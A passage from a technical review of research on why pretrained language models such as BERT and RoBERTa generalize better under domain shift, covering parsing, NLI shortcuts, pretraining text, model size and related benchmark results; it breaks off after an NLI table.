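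Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned all of BERT, whereas ELMo's own weights normally stay frozen. ELMo also processes each sentence separately, and ESIM then compares the two using weights learned only from labelled pairs. BERT can compare them in every layer, and its next-sentence task had already trained it on pairs of passages before fine-tuning on NLI data. BERT and ELMo are similar in size but were pretrained on different text. Even the comparison of ESIM with and without ELMo is not exact, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the original code for one and another library's version for the other.

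Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, removed most of these differences, though they compared transformers with ConvNets rather than LSTMs. They trained transformers and three kinds of ConvNet, all with about 230 million parameters. They pretrained each on the same web text for the same number of steps, and also trained a version of each from random weights. Pretraining evidently helps ConvNets as well as transformers. It raised the transformer's score from 84.8 to 94.2 on IMDb and from 78.4 to 92.1 on SST-2, and the simplest ConvNet's score from 85.9 to 93.6 on IMDb and from 81.7 to 92.2 on SST-2.

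That study includes all four kinds of model but no domain shift. Tay and colleagues fine-tuned on both IMDb and SST-2 but tested each model only on the dataset it had been fine-tuned on. Swapping the test sets would have answered the question. Their one out-of-distribution test uses COGS, a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas, where the test set combines familiar words and structures in new ways. The pretrained transformer scored 77.5 and the ConvNet 76.9, compared with 95 for both on familiar combinations. The two models' scores on the new combinations are close, but this test measures how they handle a change in structure rather than a change in source or topic.

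Their results for sentence pairs show how much joint comparison improves accuracy. On MultiNLI, the pretrained ConvNets reached only about 75 per cent, while the transformers reached about 84. Adding a single attention layer between the two texts raised the ConvNets to about 83, so nearly all of the transformers' lead came from being able to compare the texts. These results are for ID accuracy, so they do not show how much of BERT's robustness on STS-B comes from joint encoding, but they make a large contribution more plausible.

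### Transformers without pretraining

The best evidence on how a transformer without pretraining handles a real change of domain comes from parsing. A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases and labels each one, and its F1 score measures how closely these labelled phrases match a linguist's. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019) trained parsers on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on three other collections: Brown (general American prose), Genia (biomedical text) and the English Web Treebank.

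Fried and colleagues' In-Order parser reads the sentence with an LSTM, and their Chart parser reads it with a transformer-style attention network. Neither used any text beyond the training sentences. They then used a pretrained BERT Large as the encoder in both parsers and fine-tuned it with the rest of each parser. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Parser | Encoder | *WSJ* (ID) | Brown | Genia | Web |
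|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Order | LSTM | 91.5 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| Chart | transformer | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| In-Order | BERT | 95.7 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| Chart | BERT | 95.6 | 93.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 |

These scores let us estimate the two brackets in the equation separately. Averaged over the three new domains, replacing the LSTM parser with the transformer parser added 2.7 points, and adding BERT to the transformer parser added another 5.5. Pretraining therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Neither step completely isolates the factor it is meant to measure, because the two parsers also build their trees differently and adding BERT Large also makes the network larger.

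The transformer parser made 21 per cent fewer errors than the LSTM parser on the *Wall Street Journal*, but only 12 to 17 per cent fewer on the new domains. If the architecture made transformers more robust to domain shift, this advantage should have grown rather than shrunk.

Fried and colleagues similarly conclude that pretraining helps in every domain, but proportionally no more in new domains than in the training domain. BERT removed 35 per cent of the Chart parser's errors on the *Wall Street Journal*, 42 per cent on Brown, 28 per cent on Genia and 37 per cent on web text. Pretrained word embeddings helped less but followed the same pattern, removing 8 per cent of the In-Order parser's errors in domain and 7 to 8 per cent elsewhere.

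Equal proportional gains are still slightly better than one would expect from accuracy alone. Among the four English parsers without pretraining (these two and two older non-neural ones), the more accurate ones had a larger proportional rise in errors on new text. A line fitted to those four on the logit scale predicts a score of 86.5 on web text for a parser with the in-domain accuracy of Chart with BERT, which scored 88.7. Across the three domains, the two BERT parsers scored between 1.7 and 2.6 points above such lines. This is weak evidence of extra robustness, because each line is fitted to only four parsers and extrapolated well beyond the best of them. The Chinese results do not support extra robustness, since BERT removed half of the In-Order parser's errors in domain but only 25 to 48 per cent on broadcasts, forums and blogs.

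The NLI results are even less favourable to the transformer without pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) includes a BERT Base started from random weights, which differs from the ordinary BERT Base only in pretraining. The table gives accuracies for models trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, and for models trained on pairs of Quora questions and tested on PAWS. PAWS contains question pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" exchanged.

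| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| RoBERTa Base, pretrained | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |

Without pretraining, the transformer was 10 points worse than the LSTM-based ESIM on MultiNLI and no better than chance on HANS. The randomly initialized BERT trained on SQuAD had failed in the same way. On these tasks the transformer needs pretraining even to match the older models in domain. The architecture alone therefore probably doesn't explain BERT's smaller performance drops under domain shift. Attention could still make pretraining more effective, but training a transformer from scratch can't test this.

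### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues also found a likely reason for the pretrained models' better scores on HANS. MultiNLI mostly supports the word-overlap rule that HANS was built to defeat, but Tu and colleagues counted 727 exceptions among its roughly 393,000 training pairs. They hypothesized that a pretrained model can learn from these few exceptions, whereas a model trained from scratch cannot. (The original HANS study counted 261 exceptions, so the two studies must have used different criteria.)

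To test it, they ranked the non-entailed training pairs by how many of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4 per cent of the training data, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The pretrained models needed these exceptions to overcome the shortcut, so pretraining had not made them generally resistant to it.

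The length of fine-tuning matters for the same reason. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept improving until about the tenth. The exceptions were among the last pairs it learned. A developer who stops training when ID accuracy levels off will stop too early, and published comparisons that used the usual three or four passes may understate what BERT can do.

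Pretraining did not help on PAWS, where all the models did worse than guessing. The Quora training data contains 247 exceptions to the corresponding rule, and PAWS sentences are much harder than those in HANS, averaging 21 words instead of 9. When Tu and colleagues trained the models on nearly 12,000 examples of each kind, every model quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90 per cent on PAWS. The number of exceptions a pretrained model needs depends on how complicated they are.

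This account would predict a recent result from fake-news detection, where the training set has almost no exceptions to a shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used corpus in which that shortcut separates real from fake articles. A pretrained DistilBERT had essentially perfect average precision on a random split of the corpus. On articles from a different distribution, it did much worse than a simple linear model, even after corrections for the changed proportion of fake articles. Validation data from the same corpus did not reveal the problem, because the shortcut worked there too.

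The same process could operate under ordinary domain shift. IMDb has many negative reviews of horror films and some positive ones. If BERT learns more from the positive ones, it will rely less on the word "horror" when it classifies reviews of other products. That would fit its high accuracy on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews, but nobody has tested this by removing such exceptions from IMDb.

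Pretraining might have this effect by changing which patterns a network learns most easily. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured this with artificial tasks in which two rules fit the training data equally well. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the negative ones have neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two properties. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has the "-ing" verb but not "the".

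There were 20 of these tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical properties with one of five surface properties, such as length or capital letters. A model's score is the correlation between its answers and the grammatical rule. The score is 1 if the model always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues ran the tasks on RoBERTa models they had pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and on the public RoBERTa Base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words.

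Most of the models could learn each grammatical property when it was the only rule that fit the training data. The main exceptions were two properties that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble learning. But when a surface rule also fit the data, only the public RoBERTa followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule. The models needed much less pretraining to learn grammatical properties than to prefer them over surface ones.

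Adding a few training sentences that contradicted the surface rule led models pretrained on enough text to switch to the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched when such sentences made up between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the training set. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. The exceptions that Tu and colleagues counted in MultiNLI make up about 0.2 per cent of its training set. By this measure, that is about enough for a well-pretrained model to use but too few for a poorly pretrained one, though rules about entailment are harder than rules about verb endings.

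The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is less informative than the rest because the public RoBERTa differs in more than the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained their own models only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the public model's pretraining text also includes news and web pages. They did not test a pretrained LSTM, so the results don't show whether one would acquire the same preference.

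### The amount of pretraining text

More pretraining text seems to help when the pretraining method stays the same, but it cannot explain why BERT transferred better than the models built on GloVe. GloVe was trained on about 280 times as much text as BERT, according to the token counts that Hendrycks and colleagues give.

Drawing on research on images, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that more diverse pretraining data and training without human labels may also be part of the explanation. Neither distinguishes BERT from GloVe, because GloVe was also trained without labels, and its text came from a crawl of the open web, which is more varied than BERT's books and Wikipedia. BERT differs in that its pretraining also shapes the layers that combine words.

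Pretraining those layers can take surprisingly little text. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, pretrained a small transformer called ELECTRA on nothing but the training texts of the task itself, then fine-tuned it on the same texts with their labels. In ELECTRA's pretraining, one network fills in masked words and a second learns to detect which of its guesses are wrong. The second network is the one that later learns the task. For comparison, they used the same network with random weights, with pretraining on an equal amount of Wikipedia, and with standard pretraining on books and Wikipedia. Some of the accuracies:

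| Dataset and size of its text | Random weights | Own text | Equal amount of Wikipedia | Standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics), 27MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Quora (paraphrases), 43MB | 82.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| MultiNLI, 65MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Amazon (sentiment), 1,427MB | 93.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

On seven of ten datasets, the model pretrained on the task's own text beat the one with standard pretraining, which had used 10 to 500 times as much text. MultiNLI was one of the exceptions. Much of the gain in ID accuracy therefore comes from pretraining itself, not from knowledge found only in a large outside corpus.

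In some experiments, Krishna and colleagues pretrained a model on one dataset's text, then fine-tuned it on another dataset's labelled examples and tested it on that second dataset. They call this out-of-distribution, but it differs from domain shift because the labelled examples and test data come from the same dataset. In 88 per cent of cases, this pretraining gave more than half the benefit of standard pretraining. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the model pretrained on MultiNLI's text scored 78.3, compared with 79.4 for standard pretraining and 53.2 for random weights. The model pretrained on Amazon reviews scored only 66.1, despite having over 20 times as much text. These results show that pretraining carries over to new tasks when there are labelled examples for them, but not how well a model does on a source for which it has none.

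Testing two versions of ELECTRA on IMDb would show whether pretraining on text from outside the task adds robustness. They have the same architecture and almost the same in-distribution accuracy on Amazon reviews, at 96.3 for the version pretrained on the task's own text and 96.1 for the one with standard pretraining. Results on the Quora pairs give some reason to expect a difference. The two kinds of pretraining gave nearly equal accuracy there too, but exactly one of the two models was right on 8.9 per cent of pairs, compared with about 5 per cent for two fine-tuning runs from the same pretraining.

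### Overlap between pretraining text and test domains

BERT and RoBERTa may do well on "new" domains because they saw similar text in pretraining. RoBERTa's pretraining text includes news articles, which are the genre of some test sets, and web pages, which may include reviews. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia articles, which are further from most of the test domains, though Wikipedia's articles on films often quote critics.

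The objection can mean that the pretraining text contained the test examples. For sentiment and NLI, this would help less than it seems, because the copied text would usually come without the label, except where a web page shows a review beside its star rating. It could help more on ReCoRD, where the answers are words removed from published news articles. It could not have helped BERT much with MultiNLI hypotheses, because crowd workers wrote them for the dataset.

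Some evidence suggests that pretraining helps more when the test genre resembles the pretraining text. BERT removed the largest share of parsing errors on Brown's general prose and the smallest on Genia's biomedical abstracts, and Fried and colleagues suggest that similarity to the pretraining text may be the reason. In reading comprehension, BERT's lead over DocQA was likewise larger on Wikipedia passages than on web snippets.

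But familiarity explains only part of the benefit. Even on Genia, BERT removed 28 per cent of the Chart parser's errors and 38 per cent of the In-Order parser's. Krishna and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing pretraining on the task's own text with pretraining on an equal amount of Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia instead lowered scores by no more than about 1.5 points on any of the ten datasets, whereas pretraining on Wikipedia rather than starting from random weights raised them by 6 points on Quora and 13 on MultiNLI. Those are ID scores, and familiarity might matter more when the labelled examples come from somewhere else.

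GloVe is again a useful control, because its web crawl is more likely than BERT's corpus to have included film and product reviews. The GloVe LSTM and ConvNet still lost far more performance than BERT when moved from IMDb to SST-2, which suggests that exposure to a domain is not enough. Exposure may help only if the layers that use it are also pretrained.

### Different architectures with the same pretraining text

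Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the older studies lack, although with newer networks and a different measure. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from Llama and Mamba models of nearly equal size that they trained on the same text. Loss here is the average negative log probability a model gives to the text it should predict, so lower is better. The table compares models with 417 to 421 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. The last column is calculated from their results and excludes MMLU, a set of exam questions.

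| Pretraining text | Network | Loss on the same source | Loss on The Pile | Five question tasks | Without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.49 |
| | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 | 4.32 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 4.78 | 4.65 |
| | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.74 |
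| | Mamba | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.76 |

Within each pair, the Llama and Mamba models predicted text from their own source equally well. On The Pile, models trained on other text had losses 1.1 to 1.4 higher than models trained on The Pile itself, while the choice between Llama and Mamba changed the loss by at most 0.13. Training data affected the loss on unfamiliar text about ten times as much as architecture did.

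The question tasks support this conclusion less clearly. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage in the five-task average comes from MMLU, where its educational pages are especially useful. Without MMLU, changing Llama's pretraining text from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowered the loss by 0.16, and changing from Llama to Mamba on FineWeb-Edu lowered it by another 0.17. Mayilvahanan and colleagues base their general conclusion on many more checkpoints and tasks than this six-model comparison includes, but the relative importance of data and architecture evidently depends on the task.

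These losses can also fall without accuracy rising. On a question task, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is more probable than the wrong ones. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 2 per cent and that of a wrong answer from 1.5 to 3 per cent, its loss falls by ln 2, or 0.69, but it still chooses the wrong answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba's loss fell along the expected curve while its accuracy never rose above chance.

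Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend with pretraining loss in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, nevertheless build on the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence". According to this correspondence, models with the same pretraining data and the same perplexity (another way of expressing a language model's loss) have the same capabilities. They mostly assume this so that they can compare designs on small models with less compute, so their paper is not an independent test of it.

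The Llama and Mamba models also answered the questions without any fine-tuning. BERT and the older classifiers first learned a task from labelled examples in one domain, so they could pick up that domain's shortcuts. Two architectures could predict unfamiliar text equally well and still differ in how readily they learn such shortcuts from IMDb or SNLI.

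## Larger models and more pretraining text

Larger image classifiers tend to lose less accuracy after a shift. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text models and did not find it, because the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT had no smaller gaps than the others. They published the ALBERT results only as a chart. For BERT, these are six of the shifts:

| Shift | ID, Base | ID, Large | OOD, Base | OOD, Large | Gap, Base | Gap, Large |
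|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 | 93.6 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 | 67.2 | 46.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Images → MSRvid | 91.8 | 92.8 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 87.0 | 88.3 | 69.9 | 63.6 | 17.1 | 24.7 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | 78.8 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 5.8 | 9.9 |

BERT Large never had the smaller gap in these six comparisons, but it had the higher OOD score in four of them. On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension dataset, its gap was less than a point wider, but it answered 13 more questions per hundred correctly on *Daily Mail* articles, so it is the better choice for those articles.

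How much of BERT Large's improvement over BERT Base carried over to new text depended on the shift. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.80 times those of BERT Base on in-distribution CNN articles and 1.70 times on the *Daily Mail*, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. From SST-2 to IMDb, the ratio fell from 1.29 to 1.08, so most of the improvement was lost.

The two shifts where BERT Large scored lower than BERT Base on out-of-distribution (OOD) text both involve Headlines and MSRpar. One unlucky fine-tuning run could explain either result, but is less likely to explain both. BERT Large had the higher OOD score on all the benchmark's other shifts in sentence similarity, reading comprehension, film reviews and NLI, and its average on Yelp was 0.4 points higher.

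*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) cites the benchmark as evidence that larger pretrained models consistently do better out of distribution (OOD), which is nearly right for OOD scores. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves conclude from the same results that larger models are not necessarily more robust, but they are describing the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores.

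### DistilBERT and RoBERTa

Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that distillation can reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and the *Daily Mail*, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. But with the test set held fixed, the two models lost about the same on average.

DistilBERT's other results are mixed. Its gaps on MultiNLI were slightly wider than BERT Base's, but on Yelp it scored higher on unfamiliar cuisines. In the larger *GLUE-X* benchmark, it scored 1.9 points below BERT Base in distribution and 2.2 points below it out of distribution, so it was somewhat worse in both settings but not especially sensitive to the shift. Hendrycks and colleagues are still right to warn that a developer who tests a compressed model only on in-distribution text may miss some of the performance lost to compression.

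The third finding is that more diverse pretraining data can improve robustness. It comes from comparing RoBERTa, which had a gap of 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb, with BERT Large, which had a gap of 5.3 points. But RoBERTa's pretraining also differed in length, batch size and method, so the comparison cannot show that the more varied text caused the smaller gap.

### Five sizes of BERT at equal ID accuracy

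A larger model usually has a higher ID score, which makes it hard to tell whether size improves OOD performance beyond that. To address this, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, fine-tuned each model on labelled samples of different sizes from the same training set, choosing the settings separately for each sample size. This gave each model a series of paired ID and OOD scores. Interpolating between the pairs gives an estimated OOD score for any ID score in the range.

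For example, suppose a small model trained on all the data scores 88 on its own domain (ID) and 80 on a new one (OOD). A larger model scores 86 and 79 after training on 1,000 examples, and 90 and 83 after 2,000. Interpolating between those two points gives the larger model an estimated OOD score of 81 at an ID score of 88, so it is 1 point more robust than the small model at equal ID accuracy.

This method needs no line fitted to other models, but it can change the amount of labelled training data along with model size. The larger model usually reaches a given ID score with fewer labelled examples, which Liu and colleagues call higher sample efficiency, so it has had fewer chances to learn the peculiarities of its training source. If the word "cat" never appears in a small sample of SNLI, a model cannot learn from that sample that "cat" tends to go with contradiction. A robustness advantage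 at equal ID accuracy could therefore come from the larger network or from the smaller training set. Liu and colleagues designed the study to test whether more sample-efficient models are also more robust.

Liu and colleagues trained five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, on sentiment, NLI and question answering. The question-answering tests included Miller and colleagues' four new SQuAD sets, TriviaQA and biomedical questions, and the NLI tests included HANS and medical sentence pairs. In separate experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text and the fine-tuning method. The table shows how each change affected the average OOD score at equal ID accuracy.

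| Change | Sentiment | NLI | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | higher | about the same | about the same |
| More pretraining text | higher | higher | about the same |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, few labelled examples | higher | higher | not tested |

Larger models needed fewer labelled examples on all three tasks, but they were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. Even there, BERT Large had no advantage over BERT Base until both reached about 92 per cent on IMDb. Liu and colleagues suspect that BERT Large trained unreliably on samples of fewer than 1,000 reviews. The question-answering result agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that size did not clearly affect effective robustness among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models.

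One sentiment result is a clear exception to the average. When Liu and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, larger models scored lower on IMDb than smaller models with the same ID accuracy. SST-2 scores rose with model size, but IMDb scores did not. BERT Base and BERT Large showed a similar pattern in the 2020 benchmark.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the IMDb reviews being longer, because a larger network does not help a model handle text longer than what it was fine-tuned on. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that changes only the length, such as cutting the IMDb reviews to a sentence or two. RoBERTa's small drop in performance on the same shift in the benchmark suggests that the right pretraining can overcome the problem.

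### More pretraining text and prompts

Liu and colleagues compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. These models were designed to differ in little besides the amount of pretraining text, so comparing them isolates its effect better than comparing RoBERTa with BERT. More text improved sample efficiency on every task. It improved average robustness for sentiment and NLI but not for question answering, although models trained on SQuAD became more robust on the biomedical questions.

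More pretraining text helped with NLI at equal ID accuracy, while a larger network did not. This would make sense if robustness on NLI depends on avoiding shortcuts such as word overlap, because Warstadt and colleagues found that models pretrained on more text were more likely to prefer grammatical rules to surface ones. Extractive question answering may offer fewer shortcuts. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and 1 billion tokens is a small amount of text even compared with BERT's pretraining data.

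Prompt-based fine-tuning turns a task into the fill-in-the-blank problem used in BERT's pretraining. For example, a developer might add "It was" and a blank after a film review, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. For BERT Base, this improved sample efficiency and average robustness when labelled examples were scarce. The benefit disappeared at about 130 labelled examples for sentiment and about 1,000 for NLI. For models trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, prompts improved sample efficiency but not robustness.

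Zero-shot prompted models were no more robust than prompt-tuned ones, and sometimes less robust, even though the zero-shot tests also included text-davinci-001, a far larger OpenAI model. On question answering, by contrast, Awadalla and colleagues found that zero-shot models lay above the trend. Less exposure to the source domain evidently does not guarantee a better OOD score at equal ID accuracy.

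### Nineteen fine-tuned models in GLUE-X

*GLUE-X* compares more model families, with between 12 and 774 million parameters. In the seven families that include two or three sizes, each step up in size raised the average OOD score by between 1.4 and 6.8 points. The gap changed much less, falling from 18.0 to 17.5 points for BERT and from 16.5 to 16.2 for RoBERTa.

The higher OOD scores mostly follow from higher ID scores. A straight line fitted to the nineteen pairs of average scores has a slope of about 1.2 and accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in OOD scores. Relative to that line, the larger BERT scored 0.3 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger versions of RoBERTa, XLNet and BART scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than their smaller versions. In the three families with three sizes, effective robustness did not rise steadily with size.

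Models with similar ID scores make the same point without a fitted line:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ID average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 12 | 82.6 | 65.3 |
| XLNet Base | 117 | 82.3 | 64.6 |
| BERT Base | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 | 81.8 | 65.0 |
| ELECTRA Small | 13 | 81.5 | 65.1 |
| T5 Small | 61 | 80.4 | 65.4 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 80.2 | 61.9 |

The first five models differ by a factor of 30 in parameters but by only 1.2 points in OOD score. T5 Small and DistilBERT have almost the same size and ID score, yet T5 Small scored 3.5 points higher out of distribution. T5 Small's largest lead over DistilBERT, 10 points, was in recognizing paraphrases, where the three T5 models took the top three places. T5 may therefore have been better prepared for that task rather than for new text in general.

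*GLUE-X* concludes that the type of model affects OOD robustness more than its size does, based on the drop as a percentage of the ID score. The three T5 models, for instance, all lost between 17.0 and 18.6 per cent. ELECTRA does not fit this conclusion well, since its three sizes lost 20.2, 21.1 and 16.3 per cent, which covers most of the range of all nineteen models. The families also differ in pretraining text and method, so differences between them may not come from architecture.

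People did the same tasks after seeing instructions and a few in-distribution examples. The best model, ELECTRA Large, had a higher average than people in distribution (89.2 vs. 87.1) but a lower one out of distribution (74.6 vs. 80.1). This comparison dates from 2022, and current models are far stronger than those tested.

### Language-model loss on other sources

Fine-tuning adds labelled data, random variation and shortcuts to any comparison of model sizes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, avoided all three by measuring only how well a model predicts text. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and found that loss on held-out pages followed

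L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, and N₀ is a constant. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested the same models on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. Loss on these sources fell in parallel with loss on WebText2, with a roughly constant gap that grew very slowly. Every increase in size made the models better at predicting unfamiliar text, but larger models were no more robust as measured by the gap. Loss on the other sources depended almost entirely on loss on WebText2, and neither model depth nor stopping training early changed this relationship. The accuracy explanation works very well in this setting, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues later showed that the line relating one loss to the other changes with the pretraining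 text.

The pattern also holds at larger sizes. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compares two transformer designs with between 150 million and 8 billion parameters. One encodes the whole input before generating output, and the other processes input and output as a single sequence. The paper reports that loss on Paloma, a collection of text from outside the training domain, scaled with model size in the same way as loss on in-domain text.

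Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on WebText2 with the same 1,024-token context as the transformers. At equal size, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but were worse on later tokens. A single sentence from a critic is short enough for an LSTM to match a transformer, but a full IMDb review or news article may not be. This could contribute to BERT's advantage on long texts. However, the comparison measured language modelling on a single source, so it does not show that transformers cope better with a change of source.

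### Examples that larger models get wrong

A higher average can hide losses on particular examples. To look for such losses, Zhong and colleagues pretrained five sizes of BERT, from Mini (4 layers) to Large (24 layers), ten times each. They fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three datasets: MultiNLI, SST-2 and Quora question pairs. They needed this many runs because two copies of BERT Base that differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning disagree on about 8 per cent of MultiNLI pairs, even when their overall accuracy is nearly equal.

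For each example, they compared how often Mini and Large were right. Some apparent losses are due to chance, so they also formed two groups that each mixed half of the Mini models with half of the Large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups must be chance. The true share of examples on which Large is worse is then at least

E[D(t) − D′(t)],

where D(t) is the share on which Large is right less often than Mini by at least t, and D′(t) is the same share for the mixed groups. On MultiNLI, with t at 40 percentage points, D was 4.2 per cent and D′ was 0.3 per cent. Large was therefore worse than Mini on at least about 4 per cent of the pairs, although its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher.

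Wrong labels explain some of the cases where the smaller model did better. Zhong and colleagues checked the MultiNLI pairs that Mini almost always got right and Large almost always got wrong, and judged 66 per cent of the labels correct, compared with 86 per cent for other pairs. Mini therefore still did better on many correctly labelled examples.

These results are all in-distribution, but they suggest how a larger model could do worse after a shift. If such examples were much more common in a new domain, the smaller model might do better there. Zhong and colleagues found no pattern in the correctly labelled ones, so we can't predict which domains those would be. They also found that larger models' individual predictions varied more between fine-tuning runs, which is another reason to distrust single-run comparisons of BERT Base and BERT Large.

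### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of a single model family at different sizes mostly report OOD scores. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares versions of the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Three of its test sets count as domain shifts, with 500 examples each:

| Test set | 0.6B, original | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, original | 4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
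| Banking77 (banking requests) | 18.4 | 19.2 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Twitter-Fin (financial tweets) | 27.6 | 38.2 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.4 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The larger model was far more accurate on all three sets, and fine-tuning the smaller one narrowed the gap only slightly. These scores are not evidence of greater effective robustness, because a model that is better at every task would produce the same pattern. The sets also differ in both labels and text, so the change is broader than domain shift.

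Model size mattered less for calibration. Averaged over all the shifts in *SHIFT-JEV*, the 0.6B and 4B models had calibration errors of 28.9 and 18.2 points before fine-tuning, but both had an error of 12.6 points afterward.

In reading comprehension, robustness increases less consistently with model size. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests models on passages with naturally occurring changes, selected because they caused errors in BERT-like models. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more robust than the 3-billion one, but larger models in the Falcon and Llama families were not always more robust. Falcon-7B-Instruct lost 28 per cent of its performance, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 12 per cent. The paper suggests that pretraining data, training method and architecture may matter as well as size.

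Model size also does not explain an advantage that generative classifiers have over ordinary ones. A generative classifier models how likely a text is under each label, instead of predicting the label directly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares the two kinds on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and finds that they still behaved differently under shift when they had the same number of parameters. In its experiments on images, making ordinary classifiers larger rarely helped.

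There is little evidence on how very large models handle domain shift in genre classification. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) describes several studies that found an OOD gap in BERT-sized models. It also mentions an exploratory study with ChatGPT that suggested a similar gap in GPT-3-sized models, but that study ran few tests and did not check statistical significance.

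The clearest recent evidence of higher OOD scores at equal ID accuracy comes from NLI. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI examples and compared them with RoBERTa and the later, similar DeBERTa, both trained on all 550,000. Each score is an average over five runs. The "harder" test sets are the six on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 per cent.

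| Model | SNLI (ID) | MultiNLI, matched | Average, easier sets | Average, harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 92.6 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 42.6 |
| DeBERTa Base | 92.6 | 84.7 | 76.3 | 42.0 |
| DeBERTa Large | 93.1 | 87.8 | 79.5 | 48.4 |
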